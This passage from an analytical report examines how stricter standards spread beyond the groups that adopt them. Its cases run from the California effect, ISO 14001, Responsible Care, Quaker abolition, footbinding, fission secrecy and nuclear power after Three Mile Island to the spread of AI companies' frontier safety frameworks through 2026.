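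A customer can put more pressure on a company than a competitor can. *Peer Effects of Commitment to ESG Goals* (Liang and Teo, 2021) describes a study by Dai, Liang and Ng of 34,117 customer-supplier pairs in 50 countries. When a proposal narrowly passed at a customer, its supplier's rating rose the following year. The study found no influence of suppliers on customers. A supplier that ignores its customer's standard can lose the contract, but a customer can usually find another supplier.

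### Strict markets and the firms that sell to them

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel used the term "California effect" for the spread of a stricter standard from one government to others. California regulated car exhaust before the rest of the United States, and federal law allowed it alone to keep setting stricter limits. From 1977 other states could adopt California's limits in place of the national ones, and in 1990 Congress tightened the national limits to roughly California's level. Vogel was responding to the fear that trade makes governments compete to loosen their rules, as Delaware had done most successfully when American states loosened their company law to attract incorporations.

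Foreign firms that meet a strict standard to export may support a similar law at home, because they have already paid to comply and their domestic rivals have not. Vogel gives the example of German carmakers in the 1980s. They already fitted catalytic converters to the cars they sold in America, so they had less to fear from strict European limits than French and Italian makers of small cars did. Salop and Scheffman described the same incentive, but here it helps a standard spread from one country to another.

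Whether a firm sells the stricter product everywhere depends on a simple comparison. Let *c* be the extra cost of making one unit to the strict standard, *Q* the number of units the firm sells in laxer markets, and *F* the cost of designing, testing and producing a separate version for them. The firm makes a single version if

*cQ* < *F*.

Suppose a carmaker sells 300,000 cars a year in laxer markets, and making a second version for them would cost $80 million a year. If the cleaner engine adds $200 to the cost of each car, fitting it to all of them costs $60 million, so the firm sells one version everywhere. If the engine adds $500, the total is $150 million, so the firm makes two versions. The firm also has to earn enough in the strict market to cover the added cost. If it sold only 20,000 cars there, at a profit of $2,000 each, it would earn $40 million and would do better to leave that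 market than to spend the $60 million.

For many years, American carmakers built one version of their cars for California and another for the other states. California's influence therefore came more through legislators who copied its rules than through carmakers who found it cheaper to build one version. It also depended on federal permission, which Congress and President Trump revoked in June 2025 for the state's newest rules on zero-emission cars.

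Software is the easiest product to vary between markets. When European law required Apple to allow rival app stores on the iPhone in 2024, Apple allowed them in the European Union but not in the United States. An AI developer could similarly switch a filter on for users in one country and off elsewhere. It can't easily train a model slowly for one market and quickly for another, or protect the weights from theft only for European customers. A strict government should therefore have more influence abroad when it regulates how a developer trains and guards a model than when it regulates what the model will answer.

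Most of Vogel's evidence consists of cases, and he could have picked ones that fit his argument. Perkins and Neumayer (2012), in *Does the 'California Effect' Operate Across Borders?*, tested the idea on vehicle emission standards in a large sample of developing countries. Countries that exported more cars and car parts to places with strict standards tended to have stricter standards themselves. The study's main weakness is that it compares countries that differ in many ways. A country that can sell cars to Europe probably has better engineers than one that can't, and perhaps more smog and more voters who complain about it. Perkins and Neumayer controlled for such differences where they had data, but which countries exported to strict markets was not random. They also measured legal standards rather than actual emissions.

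An importing country can test a car when it arrives, but it can't tell from a roll of steel how the steelworks treated its waste. ISO 14001, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 1996, is meant to make such practices visible to buyers. Outside auditors certify that a facility has set environmental goals, assigned responsibility for them, trained its staff and reviewed the results, but the standard sets no limit on emissions.

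Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, followed the number of facilities certified to ISO 14001 in 108 countries over seven years. Firms in a country adopted the standard faster when the countries that bought its exports had already adopted it widely. Trade with countries where few firms were certified had no such effect. The result is consistent with buyers passing a standard back to their suppliers, as Dai, Liang and Ng also found. But countries that trade heavily with each other often share multinational companies, consultants and business schools, any of which could spread the standard even if no buyer asked for it.

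Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, tested whether certification made a difference at more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act treats as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others did, even after the researchers adjusted for each facility's earlier record and the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek certification. That adjustment depends on statistical assumptions because certification was not random.

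### Joining Responsible Care and meeting its standard

The chemical industry's own programme did much worse. In December 1984 gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and killed thousands of people. The public also blamed chemical companies with no connection to the plant. Facing the prospect of hostile neighbours and new laws, these companies responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accidents, transport, worker safety and dealings with the public. The Canadian industry began it in 1985, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership.

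A shared reputation encourages free riding. Suppose ten similar companies belong to the association, and outsiders judge them all by the average because they can't tell them apart. If one company spends $5 million on cleaner equipment and the industry's better name is worth $20 million, each company gains $2 million, and the one that paid is $3 million worse off. A membership badge adds another problem, because dirty companies gain much more than clean ones from being taken for average members.

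King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme using data on more than 3,000 facilities from 1987 to 1996. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, to which American plants must report their releases of listed chemicals. The study weighted the releases by toxicity and compared each plant's total with the amount expected for its size and line of business. The companies that joined the programme were dirtier than others in the same lines of business. The industry as a whole was getting cleaner, but after the programme began, its members improved more slowly than non-members.

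Companies that were already struggling to cut pollution might have joined Responsible Care for that reason, so this doesn't show that the program made anybody worse. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data from 1988 to 2001, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants whose owners had not joined. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so a member's plant typically still became cleaner. If a non-member's releases fell from 100 to 60, those of a comparable member would have fallen to about 70. The exact figure depends on how well the correction accounts for companies' reasons for joining, and on the accuracy of plants' reports of their own releases. Still, two studies with different methods found no sign that members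 did better.

The same two researchers found nearly the opposite for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. The companies, the programme and the period were much the same, so a general lack of sincerity can't explain the pollution result. A more likely explanation is that members had more reason to use what their trade association taught them about preventing accidents, because an explosion wrecks a company's own plant, injures its own staff and attracts news coverage. The harm from legal but avoidable emissions falls mostly on people who live nearby, few of whom could have identified the member responsible.

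During these years members assessed their own compliance, and the association imposed no explicit penalty on those that fell short. American nuclear operators had by then given their own inspectorate far more power. From 2005 the association, renamed the American Chemistry Council, required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. All three studies use data from before that change, so they cover the programme only under self-assessment and can't show how much the auditors improved it. These auditors, like those for ISO 14001, check whether a company has a system for managing pollution, but a company with an excellent system can still set modest goals.

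Some investors have also joined a standard without meeting it. The United Nations' Principles for Responsible Investment ask signatories to consider environmental and social issues when investing. Liang and Teo cite research by Gibson and colleagues, which found that signatories outside the United States held more responsible portfolios than non-signatories. American signatories did not, and those that applied the principles to only part of their money held less responsible portfolios than non-signatories. Many of the American firms sold funds to the general public, who check a manager's holdings less closely than a pension fund would. A researcher who measured the spread of the principles by counting signatures would have wrongly ranked the United States among their greatest successes.

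### Who paid, who could check and who could punish

| Standard | Who paid to comply | Who could check | Cost of failing | What spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailers' minimum wages | The retailer | Any employee with a pay slip | Angry staff and bad publicity | Almost nothing to other local employers |
| Social-responsibility proposals | The company and its shareholders | Ratings analysts | A lower rating | New programmes, with no measurable fall in harms |
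| Vehicle emission limits | Every firm selling in the strict market, and its customers | Government laboratories | Loss of the market | Stricter laws in exporting countries |
| ISO 14001 | The certified facility | Auditors whom the facility pays | Loss of the certificate | Certificates, with lower emissions at American facilities |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Each member | Mainly the member itself | No explicit penalty | Membership, with fewer accidents but no gain on pollution |

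The wage floors are evidence against the view that transparency is enough to spread a stricter standard. Nothing in the table is easier to check than an hourly wage, and the retailers complied almost perfectly, but neighbouring employers still did not follow them. Those employers lost nothing by declining, whereas carmakers could lose the California market and a supplier could lose its largest customer.

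It also matters who bears the cost. An emission limit applies to every firm that sells in the strict market, so complying puts no firm at a disadvantage there. A retailer that raises its wages bears the cost alone. It recovers some of the money through lower staff turnover, but this gives a competitor a reason to follow only if it also has a turnover problem and believes that higher pay would solve it.

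Checking and punishment seem to matter most after outsiders have signed up. Even government tests can fail. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only while the test was running. Independent researchers exposed this by measuring exhaust on the road, and the company paid billions of dollars because the American authorities could force it to. Responsible Care members in the 1990s, by contrast, assessed their own compliance.

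Penalties can also change which firms join. Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, compared four trade associations' environmental programmes, including Responsible Care. Only the forestry programme, whose association had expelled members for failing to comply, attracted the cleaner firms in its industry. Dirty firms gain little from joining if they expect to be expelled, and when they stay out, membership gives customers some evidence that a firm is cleaner.

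## Quakers, footbinding, fission secrecy and nuclear power: four historical cases

In 1776, Quakers in Pennsylvania and New Jersey decided to expel members who kept slaves, two centuries before the forestry association used expulsion to enforce its own strict standard. Minutes, letters and cables from that campaign and three later ones let historians trace who tried to persuade whom, which statistical studies rarely can. But each campaign happened only once, in circumstances that would have put pressure on outsiders even without the campaign.

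### Quakers and slavery

Early Pennsylvania Quakers, members of the Protestant Religious Society of Friends, owned slaves much as their neighbours did. Four Quakers in Germantown wrote a protest against slavery in 1688, but the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, which set rules for Quakers in the region, did not act on it. Fifty years later, Quakers expelled Benjamin Lay, who had stood barefoot in the snow outside a meeting house to show how poorly slaves were clothed. According to Quakers in the World's *Eliminating Slavery amongst Quakers*, he was expelled for publishing criticism of fellow Quakers, though nobody disputed what he said.

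The Yearly Meeting then tightened its position in steps. In 1754 it condemned slavery. In 1758 it removed from its leadership members who bought or sold slaves, and appointed a committee, including the preacher John Woolman, to visit slaveholders at home. Woolman tended to persuade people one at a time. When a dying neighbour wanted to leave a slave to one of his children, Woolman declined to write the will and talked him into freeing the slave instead. American Battlefield Trust's *Quakers Address the Problem of Slavery* reproduces the minutes of September 1776, which required members to free everyone they still held. Those who refused would be disowned, according to Historic America's *Philadelphia and the Birth of the Nation’s First Abolitionist Society*.

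Friends Journal's *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, 1758* says that within 20 years of the first home visits no slaveholder was left in the Yearly Meeting. But this did not mean that everyone they had enslaved was better off, because Quakers could also stop being slaveholders by selling their slaves. Many did so as opinion turned against slavery, and others promised freedom only after further years of service or the owner's death, as Friends Journal's *Inside the 339 Manumissions and Beyond Project* recounts.

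Jean Soderlund, in *Quakers and Slavery* (1985), used wills and estate inventories to find out which Quakers owned slaves. Most of the Yearly Meeting's early leaders did, but by the 1750s only about a tenth of its leaders did, and the rules tightened as that share fell. The reformers seem to have partly outlasted the slaveholding leaders rather than converted them. Soderlund also distinguishes reformers who cared mainly about enslaved people from those who cared mainly about the purity of the Society. The second group had little reason to campaign among non-Quakers.

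Some Quakers did campaign against slavery in wider society. On 14 April 1775, 17 months before the Yearly Meeting banned slaveholding, 24 men met in a Philadelphia tavern and founded the first American antislavery society. Sixteen of them were Quakers, according to Teipe (2023), *Pennsylvania Society for the Abolition of Slavery*. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780. It freed nobody who was already enslaved, and children born to enslaved mothers after it passed could be made to serve until they were 28. Non-Quakers had written the Quakers' aim into law, but the law required much less than the Quakers required of themselves.

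The best rival explanation is the American Revolution, whose talk of liberty made slavery harder to defend. Vermont, which had few Quakers, banned adult slavery in its 1777 constitution. George Bryan, the leading advocate of Pennsylvania's law, was a Presbyterian in a revolutionary government that distrusted Quakers because they refused to fight.

Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006), a history of British abolitionism, gives organising more weight than example. Many Britons disliked slavery by the mid-eighteenth century but did nothing about it. During the American War of Independence, each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty, and opposing slavery became a way to demonstrate virtue. British Quakers supplied money, printing and a national network of correspondents. They petitioned Parliament in 1783, and nine of the twelve founders of the 1787 committee against the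 slave trade were Quakers. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807. Quakers in Britain had disowned slave traders since 1761, but their example did not produce a national movement in the 22 years before the petition. It probably did make them more credible once they began to campaign.

### Footbinding and the paired pledge

Footbinding lasted about a thousand years in China. When a girl was around six, adults bent her smaller toes under the foot and wrapped it tightly, which crippled her for life. The ruling Manchu dynasty failed to stop the practice in 1665 and again in 1847. Yet once it began to end in one place, it usually ended there within a generation.

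Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, uses a coordination problem to explain both why footbinding persisted and why it ended suddenly. Parents who hated footbinding still did it because they thought a daughter with natural feet could not marry well. In 1874 missionaries founded a society for their converts and borrowed the pledge from the American campaign against alcohol. Members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet.

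Families who pledged not to bind their daughters' feet also pledged that their sons would marry only women with natural feet, which gave the daughters potential husbands. Suppose 20 families in a district of 1,000 each have a son and a daughter. If they promise only to leave their daughters' feet unbound, most families will reject those 20 young women as brides. If they also commit their sons, 20 young men must marry women with natural feet. The choice of partners is small, but a daughter's prospects no longer depend on the other 980 families.

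Mackie distinguishes the tipping point from the smallest group whose members are better off if they all stop footbinding together. That group can be much smaller than the tipping point, and it can last indefinitely because its members benefit from staying in it. They also gain from recruiting, since each new family adds possible spouses. Most committed minorities in models and experiments have no such advantage and are worse off until others switch.

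Western women founded a national society against footbinding in 1895, and Chinese reformers founded one in 1897 that eventually had 300,000 members. The societies told people that the rest of the world did not bind feet. An imperial edict against the practice followed in 1902 and a republican ban in 1912. Mackie reports that in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. In terms of the four degrees, the standard reached lasting practice across almost the whole country.

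It is less clear that the societies caused this. China had roughly 400 million people, so the largest society enrolled fewer than one in a thousand. The main rival explanation is economic. Bossen and Gates argue in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* that mothers bound girls' feet partly to keep them sitting at spinning and weaving, and that the practice died out when factory cloth made this work worthless. *Economic correlates of footbinding* (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, 2018) analysed interviews with more than 7,500 elderly women from inland, mostly rural areas. Girls who made handicrafts for sale were more likely to have had their feet bound. Two-thirds of the women asked had heard as girls that footbinding was prohibited, but they were no less likely than the others to have had their feet bound. Some families unbound a girl's feet to avoid a fine and bound them again afterwards.

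These findings have weaknesses too. The link with handicrafts became uncertain in the smaller dataset when the researchers checked it by resampling. rosehadshar (2022), in *How moral progress happens*, points out that girls with bound feet did not spin more thread per day than other girls, although one would expect them to if binding were a way to make them work. What a girl had heard about a ban is also only a rough guide to what her parents knew.

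The two explanations may apply to different places. The societies were strongest in coastal cities, where footbinding ended first and nobody did comparable surveys. Modernisation in general is a poor explanation for the end of footbinding, since Mackie notes that a missionary in 1865 thought growing prosperity was spreading the practice by letting more families afford it. Rosehadshar concludes that the campaign probably made footbinding end years or possibly decades earlier in the cities, but that economic change would have ended it in the countryside anyway. That conclusion seems about right on the present evidence, though it rests on a week's reading of secondary sources.

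### A test of the same theory in Sudan

Mackie predicted that paired pledges could also end female genital cutting, and development agencies built programmes on the idea. Mackie later wrote that he learned in 1998 that villages in Senegal had come up with the pledge independently. *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, by Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015), tested the assumption behind these programmes.

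In the simplest model, two families can arrange a successful marriage only if both practise female genital cutting or neither does. If a family values a marriage at 10 and the harm of cutting a daughter at 4, it does better by cutting only when more than 70% of other families do. Cutting spreads to every family if the share starts above 70% and dies out if it starts below, so communities should have rates near 0% or 100%, with few in between.

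Parents may lie about female genital cutting, so Efferson and colleagues looked for physical evidence. In the Sudanese state of Gezira, families put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. In 2013 photographers and doctors visited 45 communities just after the cutting season and examined about 2,300 girls who were starting school. The doctors also asked each girl whether she had been "purified", the local term. One community had an estimated rate of 100%. Rates in the other 44 were spread between the extremes, with no gap separating communities that cut from those that didn't.

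A single community could still contain two groups of families that rarely intermarry, each with its own norm. The researchers therefore tested whether 2,260 adults associated pictures of cut or uncut girls with pleasant words. Two norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but the scores formed only one. Coordination still mattered to some people, since every community had families who said they would refuse a marriage over cutting. But many families lived next door to others who had made the opposite choice.

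Public pledges may attract mainly families already inclined to stop cutting, according to a University of Zurich summary. Vogt says in the summary that the other families may have private reasons for cutting that have little to do with matching their neighbours.

More recent evidence from Ethiopia supports the same conclusion. Myers, Gurmu and colleagues (2025), in *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia*, surveyed 5,163 adults in nine neighbouring areas. Only 6.3% wanted cutting for a daughter or daughter-in-law, although some probably hid their views because cutting is illegal. People were more likely to favour it if someone they chatted with, respected or could borrow from did, so social influence seems to matter even where coordination over marriage does not. But Myers and colleagues also note that nobody has specified how quickly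 a practice should vanish after it passes a tipping point. Without a predicted speed, a defender of the theory can say that a community with a low rate is still on its way to zero.

None of these studies examined footbinding, so Mackie's theory could still be right about Shanghai in 1900 even if it is wrong about Gezira in 2013. But their results do mean that a practice's sudden collapse in one country is weak evidence that the same pledge will work on a different practice elsewhere.

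### Physicists and the fission secret

Around the end of 1938, physicists discovered that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York to escape the coming war, wanted to keep such results from Nazi Germany.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was also investigating whether fission releases neutrons. In a memoir printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled saying that nobody should publish if the experiments found neutrons. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), the letter was more tentative, and Szilard wrote that perhaps steps should be taken and that a cable might follow. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also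 wrote to Joliot-Curie about fission but did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

The physicists at Columbia had just found the same thing. Fermi thought secrecy violated scientific morality but went along with the majority, and the group asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold its papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists keep sending papers to journals, which would record who had made each discovery first but delay printing. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately.

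This was a conditional commitment, and it nearly worked. Only the French still had to agree. Two leading British physicists had promised support, a rival group in Washington had agreed to withhold future papers, and Niels Bohr was willing to ask his institute in Copenhagen to wait, though he doubted the secret could be kept.

Joliot-Curie's team had several reasons to refuse. They believed in open science and did not expect a bomb for many years, if ever. They doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the French could lose the credit and with it the money for their research on nuclear power. They had also seen a news release that wrongly suggested an American group had already announced their result. They first replied that the proposal was "very reasonable" but too late. A day or two later,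 they cabled again to say they would publish.

Szilard had argued that the Americans should withhold their results even if the French published, because they could then read French work without revealing their own. Columbia's physicists disagreed and released their papers. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. At this stage the standard had led only to promises and a few weeks' delay in publication.

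After war began in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the neutral United States mostly kept publishing. Szilard withheld one of his own papers in February 1940 and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis. When a government committee met in April, the only suggestion he got was that the physicists censor themselves.

One result they did withhold that spring may have mattered a great deal. Fermi and a colleague had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but eventually agreed when a senior colleague asked. German scientists later measured this absorption incorrectly and gave up on carbon. The secrecy also left British scientists thinking that carbon was a poor choice.

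In June 1940 *Physical Review* printed a discovery that pointed towards plutonium, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already organising a more systematic scheme. He asked journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. The committee would circulate sensitive papers to a few researchers and eventually publish them with their original dates, so that the authors kept credit. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement. American physicists were now keeping their work secret, even though this did some harm to their careers.

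The war is a rival explanation, and it accounts for most of the timing. France was collapsing when Breit wrote to the editors. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. British, French and German scientists had also become secretive without adopting Szilard's scheme. But the war doesn't explain why American physicists had a workable system 18 months before the United States entered it. Weart reports that Szilard and his friend Eugene Wigner had alerted Breit to the problem in long conversations, and Breit's plan kept the main features of the 1939 proposal. His plan needed only a few editors to cooperate, whereas the earlier pact could fail if a single laboratory refused.

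### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Little radiation escaped, but the accident turned much of the public against the whole industry. By the end of the year the electricity companies that owned American reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards above the legal minimum and inspect one another's plants.

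Nearly the whole industry joined INPO at once, so hardly any outsiders were left to follow its example. The closest thing to a stricter group was the US Navy's reactor programme. Former naval officers held many of INPO's senior posts and brought the Navy's approach to training and discipline.

INPO's teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, spend about two weeks at a plant and return roughly every two years. They grade it from 1 to 5. The public doesn't see the grades, but the heads of the companies learned at an annual meeting how their plants compared with the others. An insurer owned by the companies later tied its premiums to the grades.

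The hardest test came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by the Philadelphia Electric Company. The *Peach Bottom chronology* by Three Mile Island Alert, a group critical of the industry, records that an INPO evaluation in December 1984 found "clear evidence of declining performance" and called the problems longstanding. In 1985 a government inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls. The problems continued until March 1987, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators regularly slept on duty. INPO then judged the company's recovery plan inadequate and took its criticism to the company's board in early 1988. The company's two most senior executives soon left, and the plant restarted in 1989.

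INPO had identified the decline more than two years before the shutdown but could not make the company fix it. Once the plant was closed and losing money, INPO's criticism helped remove the people in charge. Peer pressure seems to have worked on management only after the regulator made it expensive for the company to do nothing.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* argues that nuclear companies accepted intrusive inspections because another serious accident anywhere could have closed all their plants. The companies were also tied financially, since the Price-Anderson Act requires every reactor owner to pay a retrospective premium if an accident's damages exceed the insurance on the plant where it happened. Any company that ignored its peers risked intervention by the NRC.

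Chemical companies shared a reputation too, but their Responsible Care program had no outside inspections or explicit penalties in its early years. There were also fewer nuclear companies, and they ran similar plants. Unlike AI developers, they mostly served separate territories, so a company lost little by telling another how to run its plant better.

The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. INPO may not have caused all of this drop, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident, and a reactor earns more when it runs without interruption. Almost every plant belonged to INPO, so researchers have no comparable group of non-members to measure its effect against.

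Critics doubted that the NRC was much of a threat. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) describes reactors that ran for years with known safety flaws and reports that many observers thought the industry had captured the agency. That complaint mostly concerns unresolved technical problems, which a count of shutdowns would miss. INPO may have made companies much better at operating their plants without making them pay for expensive changes to the plants. If so, the stricter standard changed costly practices in training and daily operation, but perhaps not in design.

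### What four selected cases can suggest

People remember these four cases because the standards eventually spread, but other Quaker standards didn't. In the same 1776 minutes that required members to free their slaves, the Quakers also told them to stay out of governments at war and out of business that promoted war. Both rules carried the same threat of discipline, but hardly any outsiders became pacifists. The Quakers' sincerity and consistency therefore can't by themselves explain why outsiders turned against slavery. A fair estimate of how often strict groups succeed would have to include many such failures, most of which historians haven't written about.

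A shock also preceded or accompanied the spread in every case. There was a revolution for the Quakers, military defeat and foreign pressure for footbinding in China, a world war for fission secrecy, and a reactor accident for nuclear power. These cases therefore cannot show whether a standard would have spread without a shock, or how often a shock passes without any standard spreading because no group had prepared one.

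The four cases suggest that copied details are better evidence of a stricter group's influence than the order of events, which is weak evidence in all four. Breit's plan has recognisable features of Szilard's, and the Chinese societies used the missionaries' unusual double pledge. A common cause would not easily explain these similarities. Breit's plan and the Chinese societies also left people with less to lose by joining, because Breit's committee protected scientists' claims to their discoveries and the pledge provided marriage partners. Joliot-Curie had been offered similar protection in 1939 but still refused because he did not trust the other laboratories to keep the agreement.

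## AI safety frameworks: what other companies adopted, 2023 to 2026

AI companies date and number the versions of their safety policies, so anyone can check which company published an idea first and how closely later policies resemble it. The first such policy was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published on 19 September 2023. The idea came from METR (then called ARC Evals), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

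METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy in which the developer decides in advance which abilities would be too dangerous for its current protections, then tests its models for early signs of them. For example, if a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon, its developer needs safeguards that reliably stop users from getting this help, and security that stops thieves from copying the model's weights. The developer should not let anyone use the model, including its own staff, without those safeguards. If its security is inadequate, it should also stop developing further models with that ability until the security is good enough.

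### From one company to twelve

OpenAI promised a similar policy in October 2023, in *Frontier risk and preparedness*. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policies, dates the finished document to 18 December, three months after Anthropic's. Google DeepMind announced its own policy on 17 May 2024 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). Anthropic's claim that both companies followed within a few months is fair for OpenAI, but Google DeepMind followed eight months after Anthropic.

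Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. According to the UK Government, each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in early 2025. Each company would define in its framework what level of risk was intolerable, and would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that level. Four more companies signed later.

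Naver, a South Korean internet company, and Magic, a small American developer of coding models, published frameworks in mid-2024. The other seven companies followed in 2025: Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, the Canadian company Cohere and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Google DeepMind issued the second version of its framework on 4 February 2025, days before the Paris summit (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, 2025). By November, at least 12 companies had frameworks, more than twice as many as at the start of the year (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2025).

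METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had still published nothing in December 2025: 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI in China, Mistral AI in France, Inflection AI in the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. IBM and Samsung had published documents, but these did not cover severe risks in the same way.

None of the twelve companies with frameworks was Chinese. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, had not signed the Seoul commitments. But in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed separate safety commitments written by a Chinese industry alliance. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework with "red lines" that no model should cross. So the idea reached China, but by the end of 2025 the leading Chinese companies had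 endorsed safety only in general terms and had not published tests and thresholds that outsiders could hold them to.

The number of adopters then levelled off for a time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* still counted 11 companies besides Anthropic after February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic has since revised the policy four more times, to version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

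### What the later frameworks copied

The basic structure spread widely. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for models in use, and eleven describe security for the weights. Nine set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company needs stronger protections. Nine also give conditions for not releasing a model. Eight give conditions for halting a model's development, and those from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI do not. Only seven companies say they will try to draw out a model's full abilities when testing it, although tests that don't do this can miss dangerous abilities.

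Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies share some similar wording. Anthropic's first threshold for weapons of mass destruction concerns help for people with "basic technical backgrounds", and OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns help for anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". But both phrases come from revised versions, which the companies wrote after they had been able to read each other's policies for more than a year.

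Judging by the labels in their frameworks, later adopters often borrowed from companies other than Anthropic. Anthropic modeled its numbered AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and the scheme did not catch on elsewhere. Microsoft grades risks as low, medium, high or critical, as OpenAI's first framework did. Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" is close to Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". By 2025 a company that wanted a framework had several to choose from, including Anthropic's.

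The frameworks also cover different dangers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon all include AI that could speed up AI research. Meta covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Cohere leaves out autonomous AI because it considers research on the threat immature, and focuses on harms such as malware and illegal discrimination.

Three companies had put part of the scheme into practice by August 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with stronger protections because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic was first, with Claude Opus 4 in May. The other releases were OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. This is better evidence of spread than the documents, because the protections cost money and annoy some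 customers. But their models were reaching similar abilities at about the same time, so each company may have been following its own policy.

### Scores against the standards of older industries

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions about them. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 50% on one it covered moderately well, and 100% on one it covered almost as well as possible. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

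The table puts their overall scores next to METR's findings on halting development.

| Company | First framework | Score | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 34% | Yes, until February 2026 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 33% | Yes |
| G42 | 2025 | 24% | Yes |
| Meta | February 2025 | 21% | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 20% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 2025 | 18% | Yes |
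| Amazon | 2025 | 18% | No |
| xAI | 2025 | 16% | No |
| Nvidia | 2025 | 16% | Yes |
| Magic | 2024 | 11% | Yes |
| Naver | 2024 | 10% | No |
| Cohere | 2025 | 8% | No |

Low scores are unsurprising because the field is young and the criteria are deliberately demanding. Comparing companies with what the industry already promises is more useful. Stelling and colleagues combined the highest score any company achieved on each criterion into a "peer ceiling". Suppose one company scores 75% on audits and 25% on thresholds, while another scores 0% and 50%. If the two criteria count equally, the companies average 50% and 25%, but a company that copied the better practice on each criterion would score 62.5%.

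The peer ceiling for the real companies is 54%, three times the median of 18%. It is probably a little too high, because taking the best of twelve partly subjective scores favors scores that were too generous. Even so, most companies could improve their frameworks a great deal by adopting practices already in other companies' frameworks.

The gap between the ceiling and the median is widest for governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. Anthropic scored 75% for describing an executive responsible for managing risk, but the median company scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits. Banks and airlines have had such arrangements for decades, so companies more likely left them out because an auditor or risk officer can delay or stop a launch than because nobody knew how to set them up.

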